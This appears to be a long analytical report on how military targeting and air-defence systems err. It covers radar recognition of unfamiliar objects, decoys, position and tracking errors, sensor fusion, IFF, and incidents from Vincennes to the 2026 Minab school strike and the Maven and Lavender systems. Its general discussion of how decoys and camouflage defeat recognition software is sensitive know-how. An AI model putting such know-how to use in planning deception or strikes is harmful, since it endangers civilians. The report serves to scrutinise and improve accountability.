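Researchers usually score these detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar object as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another common measure, used in *SASep* (2025), sets the cut-off so that the system accepts 95% of familiar objects, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. This measure is closer to what an officer needs, because a system in use has only one cut-off at a time.

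The US Air Force Research Laboratory has helped run a public contest on this problem. *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2024) reports results on radar images of ten types of civilian vehicle from Dayton, Ohio. The test used a different part of the area from the training data and added 2,000 images of unfamiliar objects. The organisers began the 2025 round with the same design. *CSRN* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2025), the paper on that year's winning entry, gives the round's results.

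| Entry | Familiar vehicles named correctly | AUROC for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 winner | 37.9% | 0.83 |
| 2024 fourth place | 38.8% | 0.24 |
| 2024 fifth place | 10.4% | 1.00 |
| 2025 winner | 31.8% | 0.77 |
| 2025 fourth place | 22.6% | 0.88 |

Random guessing would name 10% of the vehicles correctly. The fourth-place team in 2024 named vehicles about as well as any other team that year, but its detector usually rated familiar vehicles as stranger than unfamiliar ones. The fifth-place team separated familiar from unfamiliar vehicles perfectly but named vehicles no better than chance, so its program may have picked up a difference between the two sets of images that had little to do with the vehicles. No entry in the table was good at both naming vehicles and detecting unfamiliar ones. On five standard tests with ordinary photographs, the best method in *SphOR* (2025) scored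 between 0.84 and 0.99, but those tests did not involve radar or a change of location.

There are few such results for images taken from above. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to unfamiliar objects in remote sensing.

A known vehicle can also be unfamiliar from a new angle. Shaya calls his networks' errors on such vehicles confident misidentifications, but he reports only the labels and not the confidence scores, so it is unclear how many a confidence cut-off would have caught. His suggested check on the viewing angle does not depend on the scores.

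Unfamiliar objects are hardest to identify as unfamiliar when they closely resemble familiar ones. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) found that its measure of uncertainty could fail in these cases because the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the objects rather than to a flaw in the measure, so it adds a second stage of checking. A civilian version of a military truck would present this problem to a targeting system.

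### Ordinary change and deliberate deception

Weather, new vehicles and field repairs can make a target look different from its training images. Camouflage, decoys and deliberate changes to a vehicle's appearance can do the same, and the software may be unable to tell whether mud on a truck was put there on purpose. But deliberate changes need different tests from other changes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, therefore lists changes in the target and its surroundings separately from deliberate interference.

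Testers can film vehicles in snow, measure the error rates and expect similar results in similar snow. But a measured error rate may not hold against an enemy who discovers what the software misses. If software misses 5% of trucks in a test and the enemy works out what those trucks had in common, it can try to give the rest of its fleet the same feature. The miss rate could then be far above 5%, even though the test was accurate at the time.

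Decoys can lower precision without changing the software's performance on real vehicles. In the earlier example, 19 of about 39 reports were correct. If the enemy adds 20 decoys and the software reports 18 of them as military trucks, it makes about 57 reports and only a third are correct. These errors may have high confidence scores, since a good decoy resembles the images the software learned from. For the same reason, a detector of unfamiliar objects is a weak defence against decoys.

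An attack on a decoy may only waste a weapon, but it could kill people if the decoy is near houses. If one side disguises military vehicles as civilian ones, an opponent that keeps missing them may lower its confidence threshold or widen its target profile. Its software will then report more real civilian vehicles as targets.

In civilian experiments, small changes have badly misled recognition software. Popular Science describes researchers who altered a road sign so that a Tesla read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph and sped up, and others who got a program to label an apple as an iPod. Each is a single demonstration, so they do not show how often deception succeeds or how well it would work against a drone at long range.

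There appear to be no public error rates for fielded targeting software against decoys or camouflage. There is equally little evidence that defences against them work. The improvements in calibration described above came from tests with cloud, degraded sensors and new locations, none of which involved an opponent trying to defeat the software. Developers can train software on known decoys, but good results on those would not show how the software handles decoys that the enemy designs afterwards.

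### Measuring the warning

A system's confidence can stay high when its accuracy collapses, so it needs another way to signal that an estimate is unreliable. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested such a signal with software that predicts from camera images whether a machine will stay safe. In darkness, blur and two other disturbances, the AUROC of the software's predictions fell from 0.944 to between 0.676 and 0.774, and standard recalibration also became less accurate. Adjusting the confidence with a separate measure of how abnormal the conditions were gave a lower calibration error than any of the standard methods compared.

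They also tested how well the warning measure separated abnormal conditions from normal ones. For one of the disturbances, its AUROC was 0.843, which made it useful, but it would still miss some abnormal conditions or give false warnings in normal ones.

A targeting system needs the same kind of test, with both error rates measured at the cut-off it will use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles are of types missing from the training data, and the system gives a warning for 80% of these and 5% of the others. It will correctly warn of 40 unfamiliar vehicles, miss the other ten and give about 48 needless warnings. The officer can plan for these errors only if someone has measured both rates.

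Those figures will be too optimistic if developers tune the warning on the same unfamiliar objects that testers use to check it. Testers therefore have to keep some kinds of object secret from the developers. They also have to report results separately for bad weather, new vehicles and decoys, because a warning that catches nearly every image spoiled by fog may still miss most decoys.

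## Locating and tracking a target, and combining several sources

A confidence score applies to an object in an image, but a weapon needs a position on the ground. If the target is moving, that must be the position where the target will be when the weapon arrives. An officer may also need reports from other sensors to decide whether the label is right. Each of these steps has its own errors, and some of the worst air-defence mistakes began with data that was attached to the wrong object or never received.

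### How position errors add up

The target location error is different each time a system reports a position, so engineers often summarise many reports with the circular error probable (CEP). This is the radius of a circle, centred on the true position, that contains half of the reported positions. An officer who reads "CEP 10 m" as "accurate to within 10 m" will be wrong half the time. If the errors are equally likely in every direction and follow the usual bell curve, the share of reports within a distance *r* of the true position is

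share = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²).

With a CEP of 10 m, about 94% of the reported positions would be within 20 m of the truck.

Suppose a drone 3 km above the ground films a truck 4 km away, measured along the ground. The system calculates the truck's position from the drone's position, the camera's direction and a map of ground heights. The table gives the effect of invented but plausible errors in these three inputs, measured along the line between the drone and the truck.

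| Source of error | Typical error | Effect on the truck's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's own position | 5 m | 5 m |
| Camera's angle, up or down | 0.1 degrees | about 15 m |
| Height of the ground on the map | 10 m | about 13 m |

If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel on average. Engineers therefore square them, add the squares and take the square root, which gives about 20 m here. If all three pushed the position the same way, the total error would be 33 m.

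The viewing angle makes a large difference. From 12 km away at the same height, the 10 m error on the map would move the reported position by 40 m. Errors are usually larger along the line of sight than across it. In the example, the sideways error is about 9 m, so the reported positions would form a long ellipse around the truck. A single CEP does not show this elongation, which matters if there are houses directly behind the truck.

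Taking more measurements reduces only random errors. If a camera is mounted slightly crooked, averaging 100 frames gives a consistent position that is still wrong. An accurate weapon does not correct a position error either, because it flies to the position it receives. If that position has a CEP of 20 m and the weapon's own CEP is 5 m, the combined CEP is about 21 m.

### What a delay does

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) travels 600 m in one minute. The 20 m error in the example hardly matters beside that distance, and a better camera mount would be a waste of money unless the army also shortened the delay. The delay includes the time to send the image, run the software, get approval and fly the weapon to the target. A speaker at the 2016 ICRC meeting listed the speed of communication between components among the factors affecting the performance of missile-defence systems.

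If nobody knows which way the vehicle went, after one minute it could be anywhere within 600 m of its last position, an area of about 1.1 square km. After two minutes the area is four times as large. Software can narrow this down by assuming the vehicle will keep its speed and stay on the road. But if its speed estimate is wrong by 1 metre per second, the prediction will be 60 m out after a minute, and if the driver turns at a junction, the prediction may be useless.

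Delay also affects data on parked vehicles. If a truck has left and another vehicle has parked in its place, the recorded position will still be accurate but the label will be wrong.

### Tracking and identity swaps

A tracking program links detections from successive images into a track, a numbered record of one object's movement. It predicts where each object will be in the next image, looks for a detection near that point, and updates the track if it finds one. An object's label usually stays with its track, so if software identified a military truck ten minutes ago, the operator's screen may still show "military truck" beside whatever the program is following now.

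Tracking can go wrong when two vehicles pass close together. Suppose a military truck and a civilian lorry drive under a row of trees from opposite ends and disappear for ten seconds. If both keep going, each track should continue in the direction it was heading, but if both turn round under the trees, the program will probably swap them. The civilian lorry then has the military truck's number, label and history, and the screen may show nothing unusual.

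Small risks of this kind accumulate. If two vehicles pass each other three times and the program has a 10% chance of swapping them each time, there is a 24% chance that the tracks will end up on the wrong vehicles (less than 30%, mainly because one swap can reverse another). A label that was 95% likely to be right before the first crossing would be about 72% likely to be right after the third. The operator will still see 0.95 unless the developers have made the confidence score fall after each doubtful crossing.

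Standard tracking scores can hide identity swaps. One widely used score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), starts at 100% and deducts for missed objects, false detections and identity swaps. If a program locates two vehicles correctly in all 1,000 frames but swaps their labels halfway through, it makes two identity errors among 2,000 vehicle positions and scores 99.9%, even though both labels are wrong for half of the footage. For a firing decision, testers would have to report how often the label is still on the right vehicle at the end.

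Tracks can also break, for example when a drone runs short of fuel and the crew of its replacement has to find the same truck again. If the location error is 20 m and three trucks are parked 10 m apart, the position alone can't show which one the first drone was tracking. The new crew needs either a distinguishing feature, such as damage to the truck's bodywork, or a period when both drones can watch the truck. Sari's fourth part of verification, confirming that the object about to be hit is the one in the target file, depends on this handover.

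### Combining two sensors

Another sensor can correct a wrong label. Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the improvement. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × (*d* / *f*),

where *d* and *f* are again the detection probability and the false-alarm rate.

In the original example, the odds that any one vehicle is a military truck are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each report multiplies these odds by 47.5 (95% divided by 2%), so after one report they are 47.5 to 49, which is a probability of 49%, as before.

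If a second sensor has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, a second report of a military truck multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, to about 46 to 1, a probability of 98%. Among the 1,000 vehicles, both sensors report a military truck for about 18 of the 20 real trucks and, on average, for fewer than one other vehicle. Requiring both reports means missing about two of the 20 trucks instead of one, because each sensor misses some that the other detects.

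A commander who accepted a report from either sensor alone would miss almost no trucks, but the two sensors together would wrongly report about 39 other vehicles, and precision would fall to 34%. Adding a sensor therefore makes strikes more accurate only if the rule for combining reports requires the sensors to agree.

If one sensor reports a military truck and the other was working and had a clear view of the same vehicle but did not report one, the probability that it is a military truck is only about 5%. If the other sensor was switched off or a building blocked its view, the lack of a report is not evidence, and the probability is still 49%.

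### Shared errors

The 98% figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent, and they often are not. If the sensors make exactly the same mistakes, the second will confirm every false report and precision will stay at 49%. Most real pairs fall between these two cases.

| Share of the first sensor's false reports that the second repeats | Real trucks confirmed | Other vehicles confirmed | Precision |
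|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 18 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 10% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 50% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 100% (all errors shared) | 19 | 20 | 49% |

A manufacturer could truthfully report the same detection probability and false-alarm rate for the second sensor in every row. To find out which row applies, testers have to run both sensors on the same vehicles and count how often both are wrong about the same vehicle.

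Different sources can make the same error for many reasons. Two cameras may look through the same fog, or two programs may have learned from the same badly labelled images. A decoy that copies both a truck's shape and its radar echo can fool a daylight camera and a radar at once. People can also repeat the software's errors. An analyst who hears that the software has found a military truck may see one in a blurred image that they might otherwise have been unsure about.

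A camera and a signal receiver are more likely to make different mistakes, because a lorry that looks like a missile launcher will seldom transmit like one. But the operator must first check that both reports are about the same object. If the receiver locates a military radio to within 200 m and there are 12 vehicles in that circle, the signal does not confirm the camera's identification of any one of them.

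### One report counted twice

Two reports can come from the same source. Suppose a drone crew reports a military truck, and brigade headquarters copies the report into its daily summary without saying where it came from. An analyst who receives both the original report and the summary may count them as separate confirmations. On the figures above, the analyst would be 98% sure when the evidence supports only 49%.

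Computers can very quickly mistake a copy of a report for independent confirmation. If ships and aircraft share their tracks over a network, one ship's report may come back to it through another ship and appear to confirm the original. Engineers call this "data incest". They can prevent it by labelling every report with its original sensor and time, so that software can recognise copies. A report of unknown origin may be a copy, so it is safest to give it little or no extra weight.

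### What a friend-or-foe reply proves

Air defences can use identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which are not available for most ground targets. An IFF system sends a coded radio question to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A valid encrypted military reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the right equipment and current codes to send one. Civilian transponder codes lack this protection. They usually come from civilian aircraft, but a military pilot can also transmit them.

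Even a valid reply identifies an aircraft only if the system matches it to the right radar track. When several aircraft are close together, or the operator is interrogating the wrong part of the sky, the reply may come from a different aircraft.

A missing reply proves much less, because the system can fail to identify a friend but cannot identify an enemy. The aircraft may be hostile, but its transponder may also be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's codes, or the interrogator may be faulty. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article about a 2026 incident whose cause is still unclear, quotes a former pilot as saying that flying without a transponder is "not a basis to engage" and that there must also be some sign of hostile intent.

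Suppose that 500 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile approach a ship during a campaign, and that 98% of the friendly aircraft reply. Ten friendly aircraft and the missile do not reply, so a silent object has a one in 11 chance of being the missile. If the ship's own receiver has failed, all 501 objects are silent and the chance is one in 501. The crew therefore has to know whether its equipment is working before drawing any conclusion from silence.

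### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's sensors had collected the right data. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

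The inquiry had a plausible explanation for the military code. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by military aircraft. The operator had apparently left his query area fixed on the airport after the airliner flew away, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft there. The crew may have attributed a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft.

The false altitude report is harder to explain. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they read. Some later analysts point to the track numbers. The ship's system had given the airliner a new number during the flight, and the old one had apparently been reassigned to a US aircraft descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's altitude. Whichever explanation is right, the captain had only a few minutes to decide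 and had two false reports that seemed to confirm each other.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts that one Patriot killed both crew members of a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border after the aircraft's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that another killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

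The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the missing reply was only part of the cause. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because it was descending towards the battery in a similar way. The board thought the classification criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also lacked the codes for one IFF mode. The crew had about a minute to decide and little chance to check with anyone else, because much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

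The system displayed the Navy jet, an F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. In this case the error was in the track itself, which the computer had built from radar measurements and shown to the crew.

A later review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared these mistakes with the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot units in the area. If every unit could observe every sortie, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The real number of observations was surely smaller, but a test with a few hundred aircraft would have had almost no chance of revealing an error that rare. The board also criticised the system's heavy reliance on automatic operation, which suited a mass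 missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships that night.

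The Navy's investigators found problems with nearly every source that could have corrected this:

- The IFF system had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed old replies, failed to display replies in the newest encrypted mode, or did not match them with the radar tracks that the ships shared.
- Link 16, the data network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, had repeatedly failed in the preceding days and hours.
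- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was faulty. They therefore had no reason to discount the missing replies. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the system tagged the jets as "unknown" and that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unknown object flying towards the ships would very probably have been hostile. Because the observers underestimated the base rate of friendly aircraft, weak evidence of a threat looked strong.

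Better information was available nearby. Around the time of the first engagement, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly "blue tracks" on what was supposed to be a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later.

Accounts of the case differ on how much they blame the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists poor joint training, a crew that did not challenge its commander enough and a lack of cohesion in the group, but mentions no technical fault. The investigation describes the faults but concludes that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training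 for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The technical faults deserve more weight than the summary gives them. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting defects in the Aegis combat system. Better training might have led this crew to question the display, but it would not have restored the missing IFF replies, and other crews were relying on the same software.

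### A border drone in Texas, 2026

On 25 February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. In a joint statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the agencies said the drone had been "seemingly threatening" and was flying in military airspace. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* attributes the incident to the border agency's failure to tell the Pentagon that its aircraft would be there.

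This account is preliminary. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three government watchdogs to investigate, according to Reuters (2026), but no findings appear to be public. If CBS News is right, the missing information was a flight notice, and a better camera might have made little difference, because an image of a small drone may not show who is flying it. The same mistake could happen even with C-RAM, the base-defence system whose operators supply it with flight paths, if an aircraft's owner told nobody about the flight.

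## Target records, civilian presence and the software that draws on them

The troops who shot down the border agency's drone apparently lacked a flight notice, which a camera could not have supplied. A detailed image of a building may likewise not show what people use it for, so armed forces rely on records that analysts have compiled over years, often long before a war. If a record is wrong, the weapon will destroy the wrong place even when it works perfectly.

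### What a target record holds

A record of a fixed site, such as a barracks, should contain at least four entries.

| Entry | What it should establish | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the site is for and who uses it | The users leave, or part of the site gets a new use |
| Coordinates | Where the site is, and how accurately anyone knows this | An analyst works out the position from a poor map |
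| Sources | Who reported each fact and how they knew it | Several reports copy one original |
| Date last checked | When someone last confirmed the function | A minor edit makes old evidence look new |

The date on a target record has to be the date of the evidence. If an analyst corrects a spelling in 2025 in a record based on a 2013 image, the record may show 2025 as its last update, even though nobody has looked at the site for 12 years.

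Records can become wrong even if nobody makes a mistake. If 1% of military sites change their use each year, about 6.8% (1 − 0.99⁷) will have changed after seven years. In a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records, about 68 would be listed with the wrong function.

Before a record can support a strike, an officer needs to know where each fact came from, so that a report and its copy do not count as two sources. The officer also needs the date of the latest evidence and confirmation from a different kind of source. Shortly before the attack, someone has to look at the site again for signs that the record is wrong, such as a playground or a new entrance. The faster the facts can change, the closer to the attack this check must be. A house where a commander slept last night may contain only his family this morning, so it needs a later check than a bridge does.

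### No-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm

Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage, each regional command keeps its own list of protected places, including hospitals, schools, embassies and refugee camps. The information comes from intelligence agencies, other government departments and aid organisations. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, so staff have to review existing entries as well as add new ones.

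A place that is missing from the list of protected places may still be unlawful to attack. Software can also miss a listed place because of how its position is recorded. Suppose the list records a hospital as a single point at its main gate, and the software searches for protected places within 100 m of the aim point. If the weapon is aimed at a ward 150 m from the gate, the software will miss the hospital. The entry needs the outline of the whole site.

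To estimate the harm to civilians near a target, US staff follow a series of steps that become more detailed as the risk rises. They begin by checking whether homes or protected places are close to the target, then consider the effects of particular weapons. If they still expect civilian casualties, they calculate a number. In simplified form,

expected casualties = affected floor area × people per unit of area × share of those people killed or injured.

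Suppose a strike would affect 1,000 square metres of a block of flats and kill or injure half the people in that area. With three people per 100 square metres at night, 30 people would be inside, and the estimate would be 15 casualties. With one person per 100 square metres during the day, it would be five. The density usually comes from a table for that type of building and time of day, because staff can seldom count the people inside.

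The 2009 instruction warns that the method does not account for unknown passers-by. A more serious weakness is that the method relies on the target record. If the record lists a school as a barracks, staff will assume no civilians are inside, and the estimate for the building will be zero. An officer who sees a military label and a low estimate may think each supports the other, although both come from the same record.

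### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which was actually about 300 m away.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress that July. His staff had the correct street address for the headquarters, but none of their maps showed the building. An officer estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers learn this method for finding their way, but it is far too rough for aiming a bomb. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the military's databases did not have its new location, so a check for protected places near the aim point found nothing.

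Later reviews also missed the mistake. Thomas Pickering, the US diplomat who presented the findings to the Chinese government, called the process circular, because reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry that contained the same error. One intelligence officer doubted that the target was the right building and telephoned colleagues about it, but the attack went ahead. China rejected the American explanation, and most of the evidence for that explanation comes from the US government.

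### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people by MSF's count. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces a few days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. The US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry, without a normal briefing or the list.

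The crew's target was an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The crew had moved further away after an apparent missile attack, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the headquarters' coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received and chose the hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its original position, the system pointed at the correct building, but the crew relied on the description instead.

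One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match. MSF telephoned 12 minutes into the attack, and the headquarters staff took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, by which time the gunship had stopped firing. Software can compare coordinates with a list in less than a second, so an automatic check at headquarters could have saved lives.

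### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. US forces were expecting another attack on the airport and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. The missile hit a car they had followed for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and a New York Times investigation found that the containers he had loaded into the car probably held water.

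The evidence in this case was only hours old, so fresh information alone is not enough. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the people watching the car had interpreted what they saw to fit their belief that it was a threat. Eight hours of video therefore added much less independent evidence than it seemed to. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch. He concluded that nobody had broken the law of war, and recommended better checks for civilians and procedures to counter confirmation bias.

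### The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against the country. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, puts the number of dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children.

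The United States appears to have published no findings. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigation had been almost complete for several months and that officials intended to hold back the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

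The change to the site is much better established, because satellite images show it. In 2013 the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from 2018 show a football pitch and brightly painted structures, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

US targeting data apparently had not been updated. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault and that outdated data might have been the cause. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that out-of-date intelligence appeared to have been involved, and Just Security describes the reported error as outdated coding of the target by the Defense Intelligence Agency. These reports agree, but the news organisations may have spoken to some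 of the same officials.

Bloomberg later reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, someone reviewed the building again in later years, but the database stayed the same. The New York Times found that targeting staff had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, which already showed features of a school.

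According to Straight Arrow News, three sources told CNN that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. If the report is correct, the system for dating records worked, and perhaps only software that blocked approval until someone had reviewed the record could have prevented the attack.

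Several other checks were weak or absent. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* says staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, leaving more records to review. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. ProPublica reported that officials had cut the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, from ten people to one, although they later refilled a few posts. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not cross-checked this target with Israeli forces, so Israel, which has its own intelligence on Iran, had no chance to object.

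Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

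### How software turns records into recommendations

A decision-support system may handle thousands of records at once, and it must first link those that concern the same place or person. A satellite image, an intercepted call and an old file may all refer to one building, even if the file's coordinates are 80 m out and the building's name is spelled three ways. If the software links the wrong records, it can attribute a command post's history to the bakery next door. If it misses a link, a warning may remain in a file that nobody opens. At Minab the warning reportedly stayed in a separate system, so better matching within the main database could not have corrected the error.

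The software can then score and rank the candidates. A simple score might multiply a target's importance, on a scale the staff have chosen, by the probability that its record is correct. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Importance | Latest evidence | Score if the software ignores age | Score if it allows for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 10 | 7 years ago | 10 × 0.90 = 9.0 | 10 × 0.60 = 6.0 |
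| Depot | 8 | Yesterday | 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 | 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 |
| Rocket launcher | 9 | One hour ago | 9 × 0.80 = 7.2 | 9 × 0.80 = 7.2 |

The software ranks the headquarters first if it ignores the age of the evidence and last if it does not. An officer who sees only the ranked list can't tell which method the developers chose.

A formula like this also lets high importance make up for weak evidence. A headquarters with a 60% chance of being real gets the same score as a target of importance 6 that is certain to be real. It would be safer to remove every candidate whose record lacks a known source, recent evidence or independent confirmation, and rank only the rest.

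### Maven in Iran

The US used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, throughout its campaign against Iran. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal. Staff can plan strikes by clicking and dragging items in a single program, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them.

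*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. There is no public figure for how many of these targets were correct. If only 1% of the records behind 13,000 strikes were seriously wrong, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

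Accounts of AI's part in the Minab strike differ. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, because some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

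These statements could all be true. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or that an AI system first proposed the school as a target. The reported failure is that staff relied on the software for a check it did not make. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Bloomberg's sources support part of this argument. They said that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, but also that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. The public evidence cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the order.

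A comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school's new walls and entrance. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had requested this comparison. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, but that does not show how many they miss. If staff rely on the tools without knowing their miss rate, changes like those at the school could again go unnoticed.

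### Lavender and the Israeli army's reply

The Israeli army's Lavender system reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The army reportedly authorised its use after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time. If 90% of the whole list was correct, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

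The true number could be higher. Abraham's sources said the army moved the cut-off score according to how many targets it wanted, and a lower cut-off usually adds people with weaker evidence against them. The sources also said the system sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers and people with the same name as a militant. Someone using a phone that had once belonged to a militant could also be at risk, because the intelligence about the phone might be accurate but concern its previous owner.

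The article also describes how the army estimated the number of civilians in a suspect's home. If a house had ten residents before the war and half the neighbourhood had left, the software estimated that five people remained. That may be a reasonable average over many houses, but a family usually leaves or stays together, so the house may well have contained all ten people or nobody.

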